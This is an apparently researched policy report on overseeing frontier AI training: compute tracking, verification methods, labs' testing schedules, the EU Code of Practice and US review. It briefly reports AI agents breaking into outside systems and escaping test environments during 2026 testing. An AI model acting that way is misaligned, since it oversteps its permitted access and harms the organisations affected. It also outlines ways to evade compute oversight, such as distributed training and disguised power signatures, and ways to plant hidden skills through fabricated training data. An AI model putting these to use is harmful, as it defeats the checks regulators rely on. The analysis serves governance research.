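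Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that it has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and could not determine how the remaining 3.4 million were divided between smaller companies and unknown owners. The hypothetical run would need only about 96,000 chips. A building with that many would be hard to conceal, because satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The same chips spread across many small sites would be much harder to find.

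Chips normally exchange data constantly during training, so developers put them close together. Newer training methods make small sites more useful by letting each site work alone for longer and send less data. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish one developer using several clusters from a community of volunteers pooling their computers, and warn that both could make runs harder to detect and shut down.

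Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates the cost of this kind of evasion by simulating a developer with ordinary internet connections, up to two years to train, and no site more powerful than 16 H100s, a limit taken from the strictest proposal he found. Passing 10²⁵ FLOP would take 34 sites and $31 million of hardware, rising to 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶ FLOP.

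The larger run would also waste much of its compute. Rahman calculates that the resulting model would be only as good as one trained efficiently with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Evasion on this scale therefore looks unattractive for now, and the risk is greater for rules with lower thresholds. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger scales. Rahman says its assumptions about performance at those scales are usually pessimistic, so a real developer might do better.

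Shavit's traces would still work on scattered chips, as long as the chips were in the directory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, recommends tracking chips rather than data centres in its *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements, partly because chip production is so concentrated. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board of independent scientists, describes another control. Developers would notify an authority before a large run, and cloud companies would check the notification before providing the computing power. The brief says this could support a licensing system and is technically feasible, though it doesn't address the politics. The control would be less effective for developers that own their data centres.

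### How ready the hardware is

The UN brief found no consensus on whether verification built into chips could work between states. Estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is more hopeful. It says that even under pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, including installing special hardware and building a data centre that both sides had checked.

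Baker and colleagues see plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but expect that developers will be able to get round the hardware checks until research makes substantial progress. They also propose protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies. Governments could start on these measures sooner, but the measures' success would depend on how many people knew about a secret run and how loyal those people were. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites game-theoretic modelling by RAND, which also recommends combining checks on computing power with other measures, such as rules that make providers verify who their customers are.

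Some researchers are looking for methods that do not require redesigned chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that could be added quickly to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, as evidence that it ran nothing undeclared. A separate check would be needed to show whether the declared work was allowed.

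Metering electricity may also help, because large-scale training alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, and power use rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for finding this rhythm in simulated data. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, training with that disguise also took about two to four times as much compute. The method has not been tested on measurements from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

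Much of this research assumes that a hostile state backs the developer. A national regulator enforcing a domestic licence could have legal powers to enter buildings, demand records and question staff, so it could rely less on tamper-proof chips.

Verification can also create a security risk, because a cluster that repeats training has to hold valuable weights and data. The UN brief suggests confidential computing, which lets a developer and an evaluator run agreed code without seeing each other's secrets, but warns that it may not withstand attacks by every state. It also suggests neutral data centres that both parties build and guard. Outsiders can learn a great deal without this equipment if a developer lets them read its training records, as Apollo Research has proposed, but they have less protection against false records.

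### Why reinforcement learning is harder to replay

In pretraining, a developer can commit to the data and its order before the run begins, which makes it harder to fabricate a training history afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data as it attempts tasks, so the developer cannot commit to that data in advance.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how complicated the record can become. Half of the model's attempts finished within about 12 minutes, but around one training step in five included an attempt that had taken more than six hours. The developers kept updating the weights while slow attempts were still running, and those attempts continued with the new version. On average, the text used for training came from weights five versions old. To repeat such a run, a verifier would need to know which version produced each piece of text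 and which attempts the developers had discarded for being late.

The tasks also have to be repeatable. *SWE-MILE* (2026) found that programming tasks in sealed test environments replay reliably, but says that less predictable settings may need saved copies of their state. A model that learned by using live websites, for example, might not see the same pages when its training is repeated.

The verifier would have to regenerate a sample of the recorded attempts to check that the model wrote them. If it accepted the attempts as genuine and repeated only the updates to the weights, a developer could insert its own text, perhaps to teach the model a hidden skill, and claim that the model had written it.

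Reinforcement learning may also be easier to hide than pretraining. Rahman says it is easier to spread over many sites, and much of the work consists of running the model, which may look like ordinary use. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that accounting for more than 95% of a developer's computation would probably make secret reinforcement learning impractical with current methods. That is a guess, and the remaining 5% could still be large. For the company with 500,000 chips, it would be 25,000 chips, which could perform about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six weeks at the speed assumed earlier.

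## Developers' own rules for testing as compute grows

Any law that required tests during training would need to specify when they are due. In 2023 and 2024, three companies adopted voluntary policies that required new tests whenever compute had grown by a certain factor. No outside body enforced these policies, and all three companies have since rewritten them.

### The first three schedules

The schedules used effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method needs half as many operations to train an equally good model, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with that method counts as 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic (2023) planned to estimate effective compute from a model's performance, such as its error rate in predicting test documents.

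Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

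Anthropic would run the tests itself. If a model triggered a warning, the company could continue training only if the next level's security measures were in place. Otherwise it had to pause and investigate. If it found that the model was close to the next level, it could not resume until it had defined that level in the policy and put the security measures in place. Because the board had to approve policy changes, it had some control over whether training resumed. If the model had already passed the danger level, staff would lock down the weights, and senior figures including the chief executive would consider deleting them.

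OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, set a shorter interval between tests. OpenAI planned to test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The framework set no time limit for fine-tuning, though OpenAI's Preparedness team had to report on risks every month. That team ran the tests, and an internal advisory group reviewed the evidence. The chief executive, or someone he chose, made the decision and could do so without the advisory group, but the board could reverse it. OpenAI would stop developing a model if its risk remained "critical", the highest of four levels, after safeguards were in place.

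Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had the widest interval between tests. The company was "aiming" to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a model came close to a dangerous level before safeguards were ready, DeepMind would pause development or take other steps, such as designing more precise tests. It did not name a person or committee to make that choice. The forum post *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* objected that the schedule was only an aim. The wording supports this objection, since DeepMind could have skipped a test without breaking a promise.

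### One run under each schedule

Suppose the last model a developer tested was trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer now trains a new model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at a constant rate over 100 days. It uses the same algorithms as before, so effective compute equals ordinary compute and grows by 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

The twofold rule requires a test at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on day 40, and another at 4 × 10²⁶, on day 80. The fourfold rule requires only the test on day 80. The sixfold rule requires no test during the run, because training ends before compute reaches 6 × 10²⁶.

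Better algorithms bring the tests forward. If the new run were 1.5 times as efficient as the old one, each day would add 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute:

| Schedule | Same algorithms | Algorithms 1.5 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Every twofold rise (OpenAI) | Days 40 and 80 | Days 27 and 53 |
| Every fourfold rise (Anthropic) | Day 80 | Day 53 |
| Every sixfold rise (Google DeepMind) | None | Day 80 |

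The time limits could require another test. If Anthropic had last tested its models on the day the run began, its three-month limit would have expired around day 91. DeepMind counted months of fine-tuning progress, so 100 days of pretraining might not have counted towards its limit.

When a run uses compute at a constant rate, tests based on compute also get further apart in time. Under the twofold rule, the test after day 80 would fall on day 160 if the run lasted that long, because each doubling takes as long as all the training before it. The longest gaps between tests would therefore come late in the run, when the model is most capable.

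A checkpoint tested on day 40 or 80 may also score lower than the finished model would, because it hasn't yet gone through post-training. Anthropic planned to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them and relied on a safety margin to cover the remaining uncertainty.

### The safety margin

A test that detects only models that are already dangerous would often come too late. Under the twofold rule, a model could pass on day 40, become dangerous on day 41 and not be tested again until day 80. The test must therefore also flag models that could become dangerous before the next test.

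Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin, meaning that its tests should give a warning once a model was within a factor of six of the dangerous amount of effective compute. Suppose the new model in the example would become dangerous at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The warning level would be 10²⁶, and the old model might have fallen just short of it. The next test, on day 80 at 4 × 10²⁶, would give a clear warning. At the same rate of training, the model would need another 40 days to become dangerous, so evaluators could finish their work while training continued. Anthropic made the margin larger than the interval between tests to allow time for this.

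A margin of *m* and an interval of *k* leave room for compute to grow by a factor of *m*/*k* after a test falls due. Anthropic's factor was 1.5. DeepMind set both figures at six, so its factor was one, leaving no room for growth. A model that narrowly avoided a warning at one test could reach the dangerous level just as the next test was due. To be safe, DeepMind would have had to start the next test early or stop training before then.

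OpenAI did not state a margin and relied more on forecasts. It promised to have safeguards ready by the time a model reached a higher risk level, and to act if it predicted that a model would reach one. In one of its hypothetical cases, staff find a better prompting technique and realise that a model in training will probably reach "critical" risk in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has adequate safeguards.

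The companies' choices reflect a disagreement about whether a fourfold interval was too wide. OpenAI chose a twofold interval three months after Anthropic published its policy, and Anthropic accepted that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling. With the same sixfold margin, a twofold interval would have left room for compute to triple after a test fell due, while the fourfold interval left room for it to grow by only half. The extra room would have given some protection against a late test or a slightly wrong estimate of the danger level.

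The main argument for a wider gap between tests is that good tests take time. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in its public log of policy changes that it had completed its latest tests three days after the three-month limit, and said the delay had improved them (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic extended the time limit to six months and kept the fourfold interval. Its experience shows that a tight schedule can lead to rushed tests, though a company could also hire more evaluators.

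Both sides assume that the developer can measure the margin. To know that a model would need six times as much compute to become dangerous, the developer must predict how its abilities will improve as compute grows. In the same log, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin, because it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques. It relied instead on observations and rough predictions, and considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because the science was not mature enough.

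This weakens the case for any particular interval. If a dangerous skill improves steadily, testing after each fourfold increase in compute might be safe, and testing at every doubling would mostly add work. If the skill appears suddenly, a model could go from harmless to dangerous between tests even if the developer tests at every doubling. More frequent tests would help the developer notice sooner, but they could not guarantee a warning beforehand.

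### Progress that compute misses

Testing after each set increase in compute worked best when developers improved models mainly through larger pretraining runs. OpenAI revised its approach in April 2025 because this had changed. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, and "sometimes without major new training runs".

Reinforcement learning can produce such improvements with relatively little compute. Suppose the developer in the example follows its 100 days of pretraining with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, a tenth of the compute used in pretraining. The total is then 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than 1.4 times the total on day 80. If the developer counts only operations, none of the three compute rules requires a new test, even if the model has become much better at hacking.

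Users can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute for inference (running the model to produce answers). They can let it reason for longer, or have it attempt a task many times and keep the best result. This doesn't add to training compute, but a model that seemed harmless when it answered immediately might succeed at a dangerous task if given several hours.

Effective compute is supposed to reflect improvements in training methods, so it could in principle include these gains, but the developer would have to convert them into an equivalent amount of pretraining. The model's error rate in predicting text would be a poor guide for this conversion, because reinforcement learning rewards success at tasks rather than accurate text prediction. Task scores would be a better guide, but the developer would then have to test the model's capabilities to find out whether a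 capability test was due.

A single figure also hides differences between skills. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks might improve a model's programming as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, while adding little to its knowledge of biology. A figure that averaged the two gains could be too low to trigger a needed test for hacking, or high enough to trigger an unnecessary one for biological weapons.

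Time limits avoid this problem because they do not depend on how a model improved. Outsiders can also check them easily. However, a developer can make several important changes in six months, so it would need to test after large changes as well. Cheap automated tests could show when a model has changed enough to justify a full evaluation. Anthropic's 2023 policy already allowed the company to run simple tests first, and harder ones only if the simple tests showed warning signs. OpenAI's 2025 revision also emphasised tests that could run more often.

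A licensing authority could still use compute to decide which runs need a licence, but compute is less useful for scheduling tests once reinforcement learning begins. The authority could instead require tests at the end of pretraining, at intervals during reinforcement learning, and before the developer's staff start using the model.

### Current rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, commits the company to testing models "before we deploy our models and during development". A model that reaches the "high" capability level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. An advisory group reviews the safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. In 2026 OpenAI began using safety cases to review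 training runs.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, strengthening the security required for models with dangerous uses and adding a section on governance. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the stronger security but calls the governance section thin. It says the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

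Many developers' policies lack a testing schedule, a rule for stopping, or both. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nine address when or how often to test, eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven do both. Amazon's and Naver's policies cover the timing of tests but not halting, while NVIDIA's sets conditions for halting but does not cover timing. Without a schedule, a company may not learn in time that a model has met the condition for halting.

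### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

METR's comparison used a version of Anthropic's policy from before a major rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with narrower ones that depend on what its competitors do.

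Anthropic now promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic would delay until its own protections were at least as good.

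A less capable model that could help someone make a biological weapon would still need safeguards under the policy, but neither promise would apply. Even for highly capable models, Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions are met. It also says it remains free to pause in other cases and "would strongly consider" doing so.

Anthropic argues that it made the change because pausing alone might not make the world safer. It says that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose some of its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument if competitors would in fact continue. But outsiders had a fairly clear way to judge whether Anthropic was keeping the old pledge, while the new one depends heavily on the company's own view of its rivals.

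A licence that applied to every frontier developer would answer much of this concern, since no company would have to pause while its rivals carried on. Anthropic similarly writes in its new policy that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

The rewrite also replaced the fourfold interval with a publishing schedule. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic must issue a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover released models and any models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. A 100-day run could start just after one report and finish before the next. Even a report published during the run would not have to cover a checkpoint that nobody was using yet.

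If Anthropic decides between Risk Reports that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of this kind, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but staff may keep using the model in the meantime. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and any related development plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other companies' risks.

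Outside reviewers have a smaller role and cannot stop a training run. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request one. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models.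 Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

The delay to pretraining works like an approval requirement at the start of a run, except that the developer decides when to proceed. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. A licensing authority that was not satisfied could also have extended the delay, even if Anthropic was ready to proceed.

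## The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union does not require developers to get a licence to train frontier models, but its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires them to assess and reduce risk. The Act states these duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote the more detailed *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says the code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

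Signing the Code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

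### From the compute threshold to the first tests

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. Article 51 of the Act, as adopted, presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The hypothetical run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would reach that figure at the end of its third day.

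Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It would normally learn this before the run began. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but does not have to wait for an answer before training.

A company that has signed the Code must approve a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it will assess and control risks, within four weeks of notifying the Commission. If the developer notified the Commission on the first day of the invented run, the framework would be due by day 28. The developer would then give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it.

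The framework must say when the developer will test the model over its lifetime, including during training. The Code calls for light tests at "appropriate trigger points defined in terms of, e.g. time, training compute, development stages". The developer chooses these points and must justify them in the framework. The Code sets no minimum number of tests and no maximum interval, so one company could test each time training compute doubles and another only at the end of each training stage. The schedule does not need the AI Office's approval, though the office could object that it is not "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for its purpose.

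The tests at trigger points can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. If the results are worrying, the developer must broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one.

The framework must also estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The forecasts in *Certified Safe* are similar, but they predict test scores at each checkpoint instead of dates. A developer can also express its estimates as wide ranges or probabilities, which would make it harder for the AI Office to notice that a run was not going as forecast.

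Some other duties continue throughout development. Signatories must protect unreleased weights, keep a register of every place that stores them, and encrypt them in storage and transit. Security must at least withstand insiders and a non-state group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. The Code lets developers decide whether to prepare for attacks by states as well. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

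### The decision to continue and the report

In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

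To decide what is acceptable, the developer defines measurable levels of capability for these risks, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also allow a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. The Code gives no figure for the margin, which avoids the problem Anthropic had with its sixfold rule but leaves outsiders less to check.

Signatories promise to proceed with development, release or use only if they find the risks acceptable. If they find the risks unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, they must take measures to correct this "prior to proceeding". For a model in training, this most naturally means that the developer pauses the run while it adds safeguards and reassesses the risks. This is the closest the Code comes to a gate during training, but the developer decides whether the model passes, using criteria it wrote itself.

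The gate also depends on the light tests at trigger points. The Code requires a full assessment before the model goes on the market and after certain later changes, but sets no earlier deadline. If the light tests showed no warning signs, the developer could finish the run and let its staff use the model before completing a full assessment.

The developer must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would change that judgement. It includes evaluation results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also describes how the developer has used the model, including in developing other models, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

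The company can release the model on the day it submits the report. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly provides a shorter version with its main justification. The office could therefore receive the detailed test results three weeks after the public starts using the model. Companies must generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market.

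### When outsiders must test the model

In a full assessment, both the company's staff and independent evaluators must test the model. The evaluators cannot depend on the company financially or be under its control. They must also have expertise in the risk and adequate information security, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

Under one of the Code's two exceptions, a company does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that already meets certain conditions, such as having been through a full assessment. To show this, the company must find no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. A new frontier model would usually fail this test because it is more capable than earlier ones.

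The other exception applies when a company searches early but cannot find qualified evaluators. Samwald and colleagues suggest a public call lasting 20 business days as one way to search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it does not have to delay the release until an evaluator becomes available.

Internal and external evaluators are entitled to adequate access, information, staff, compute and time. Access may include the model's internal calculations and a version with the fewest safeguards. Relevant information may include training data and earlier test results. The compute budget must allow for long and repeated tests, and engineers must be available to fix software faults that could make the model look less capable than it is. Evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A doctorate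 or three years of relevant work could indicate that knowledge.

On evaluation time, the appendix says that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. It gives this period as an example, so the period is a recommendation rather than a fixed minimum. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes it correctly in one passage but elsewhere says that the Code "requires" it. Companies have often allowed much less time. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

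The recommendation applies only to evaluations in a full assessment. A light test at a trigger point could last an afternoon and involve no outsiders. A developer that chose to allow 20 business days for a test during training would have to decide whether to pause the run for those four weeks.

### Three levels of access

The Code does not specify what access is adequate for a particular model. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL1, AL2 and AL3) and match each to a standard in the Code's definition of "appropriate". Each higher level includes the access granted at the level below.

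| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What evaluators can see | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, its checkpoints and versions without safety training; read its reasoning; turn safety filters on or off | The model's instructions and tools, topics in its training data, brief statements about internal tests, and details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
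| AL2 | Fine-tune the model on their own data and change how it selects words | Probabilities of possible words, filter responses, settings, and detailed internal test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Change internal calculations and choose what fine-tuning rewards | Internal calculations, detailed contents of datasets, full internal test reports, and staff access rules | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

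An evaluator at AL1 mainly asks the model questions and reads its answers. This can reveal obvious dangers, but an evaluator can try only a tiny share of possible questions and may miss abilities that the model does not readily show. At AL2, the evaluator can bring out some of these abilities by fine-tuning the model. At AL3, the evaluator can also look in the model's internal calculations for signs that it is deliberately performing badly. Charnock and colleagues believed that no outside evaluator had yet tried this full access on a closed model.

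Deeper access makes it easier for someone to steal a company's secrets or reconstruct parts of the model. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or inviting evaluators to their offices. Charnock and colleagues argue that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, because existing technical and legal safeguards can manage the remaining risks.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or when a decision to deploy depends on the results. They also call AL1 the minimum under the Code for frontier models. AL1 may be too low for most new frontier models, because the Code says that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. By their own matching, this points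 to AL2. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that the standards will change as practice improves.

AL1 includes access to checkpoints, so evaluators could compare versions of a model and see when an ability appeared. Companies could give this access after the run finished, which would help evaluators understand the model but would not let anyone intervene during training.

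### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Until recently, the Commission relied on companies to offer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026. By then, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without agreeing on access.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate a model before release and restrict its access to the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

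Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can first request information, then evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser support the office. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

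Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, when the Commission publicly confirmed them. One set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. In October the Commission sent them formal questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November it had asked for more details, including the number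 of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a fine or market restriction against either company under these powers.

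### Whether the Commission can stop a training run

The Act does not clearly apply to a model still in training. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis in Chinese, argues that this leaves a gap for unreleased models like those involved in the summer's incidents.

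A Commission official seemed to accept part of this reading in October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official as saying the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase. But the official said the Act would apply if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Companies may challenge this interpretation in court. Even if the courts accept it, the Commission could act only after harm had begun.

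Andrš (2026) reads the Act more broadly in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, arguing that it may cover models that a company never releases publicly. A recital in the Act's introductory text supports this view, stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has also said that the rules cover a model's life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

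Even on this broader reading, none of the Commission's powers expressly lets it stop a training run. Article 93 allows it to ask a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A market restriction would keep the model from customers in the EU, but the company could continue training it. The power to ask for risk reduction is the most promising basis for a pause, particularly if the company is still training a model already on sale. But the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find serious cause for concern, and the company could argue that better security or safeguards would be enough.

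The Commission can put indirect pressure on a developer over a training run. A signatory that kept training after finding the risks unacceptable would break its promise under the Code, and the Commission could use this as evidence of a breach of the Act. A company that wanted to sell the model in Europe would also risk losing that market. These risks would matter less to a developer that planned to keep the model for its own research.

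The process may also be too slow to affect a run in progress. If the 90-day pretraining run had started on 24 August, when the first requests went out, it would have finished on 22 November. The Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic in December. Those requests did not concern a run in progress, and the Commission might act faster in an emergency, but the Act sets it no deadline for deciding whether training can continue.

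### Too weak or too burdensome

Critics who want stronger oversight object that the AI Office relies heavily on what companies tell it. Three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made this argument in an open letter to EU leaders in November, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories urged the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results. They also asked the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. Pour Demain is connected to the research on access levels through Tlaie, who works there.

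The criticism applies most strongly to the training period. The developer chooses when to test, runs the light tests and judges the results, and the AI Office may not see those results until release. Random inspections or a duty to report each checkpoint test promptly would partly address this without requiring a licence. The office could also ask for information during a run, but a company might reply that the Act did not yet apply.

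The argument that the rules are too burdensome is partly about the time and money they require. A company has to prepare detailed reports, find qualified outsiders, give them staff support and keep records for years. Charnock and colleagues accept that longer evaluations can delay releases and take employees away from other work. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The dispute over whether the Act covers models in testing gives some support to his complaint about uncertainty.

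Bloomberg reports that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could also increase political tensions. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, but his criticism covers EU technology law as a whole, so it is weak evidence that the Code's tests are excessive.

The Code reduces the burden on developers by letting small companies give less detail, allowing developers to skip some steps for models no riskier than earlier ones, and not requiring them to repeat assessments that are still valid. Most of the remaining work falls shortly before release. During training, a developer can meet the testing requirement with automated checks at points it has chosen, and companies that follow their own safety policies probably already run many such checks.

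## The United States: review before release, and bills that would reach training

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, as ARI notes, but Congress was still considering its own bills in the autumn of 2026. That summer, the government began reviewing new models under an executive order that made the review voluntary, and it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already in use. Neither step applied to training, but a bill in the House of Representatives would let the government suspend a training run.

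### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. He had postponed a ceremony planned for 21 May because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its wider release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The signed order allows up to 30.

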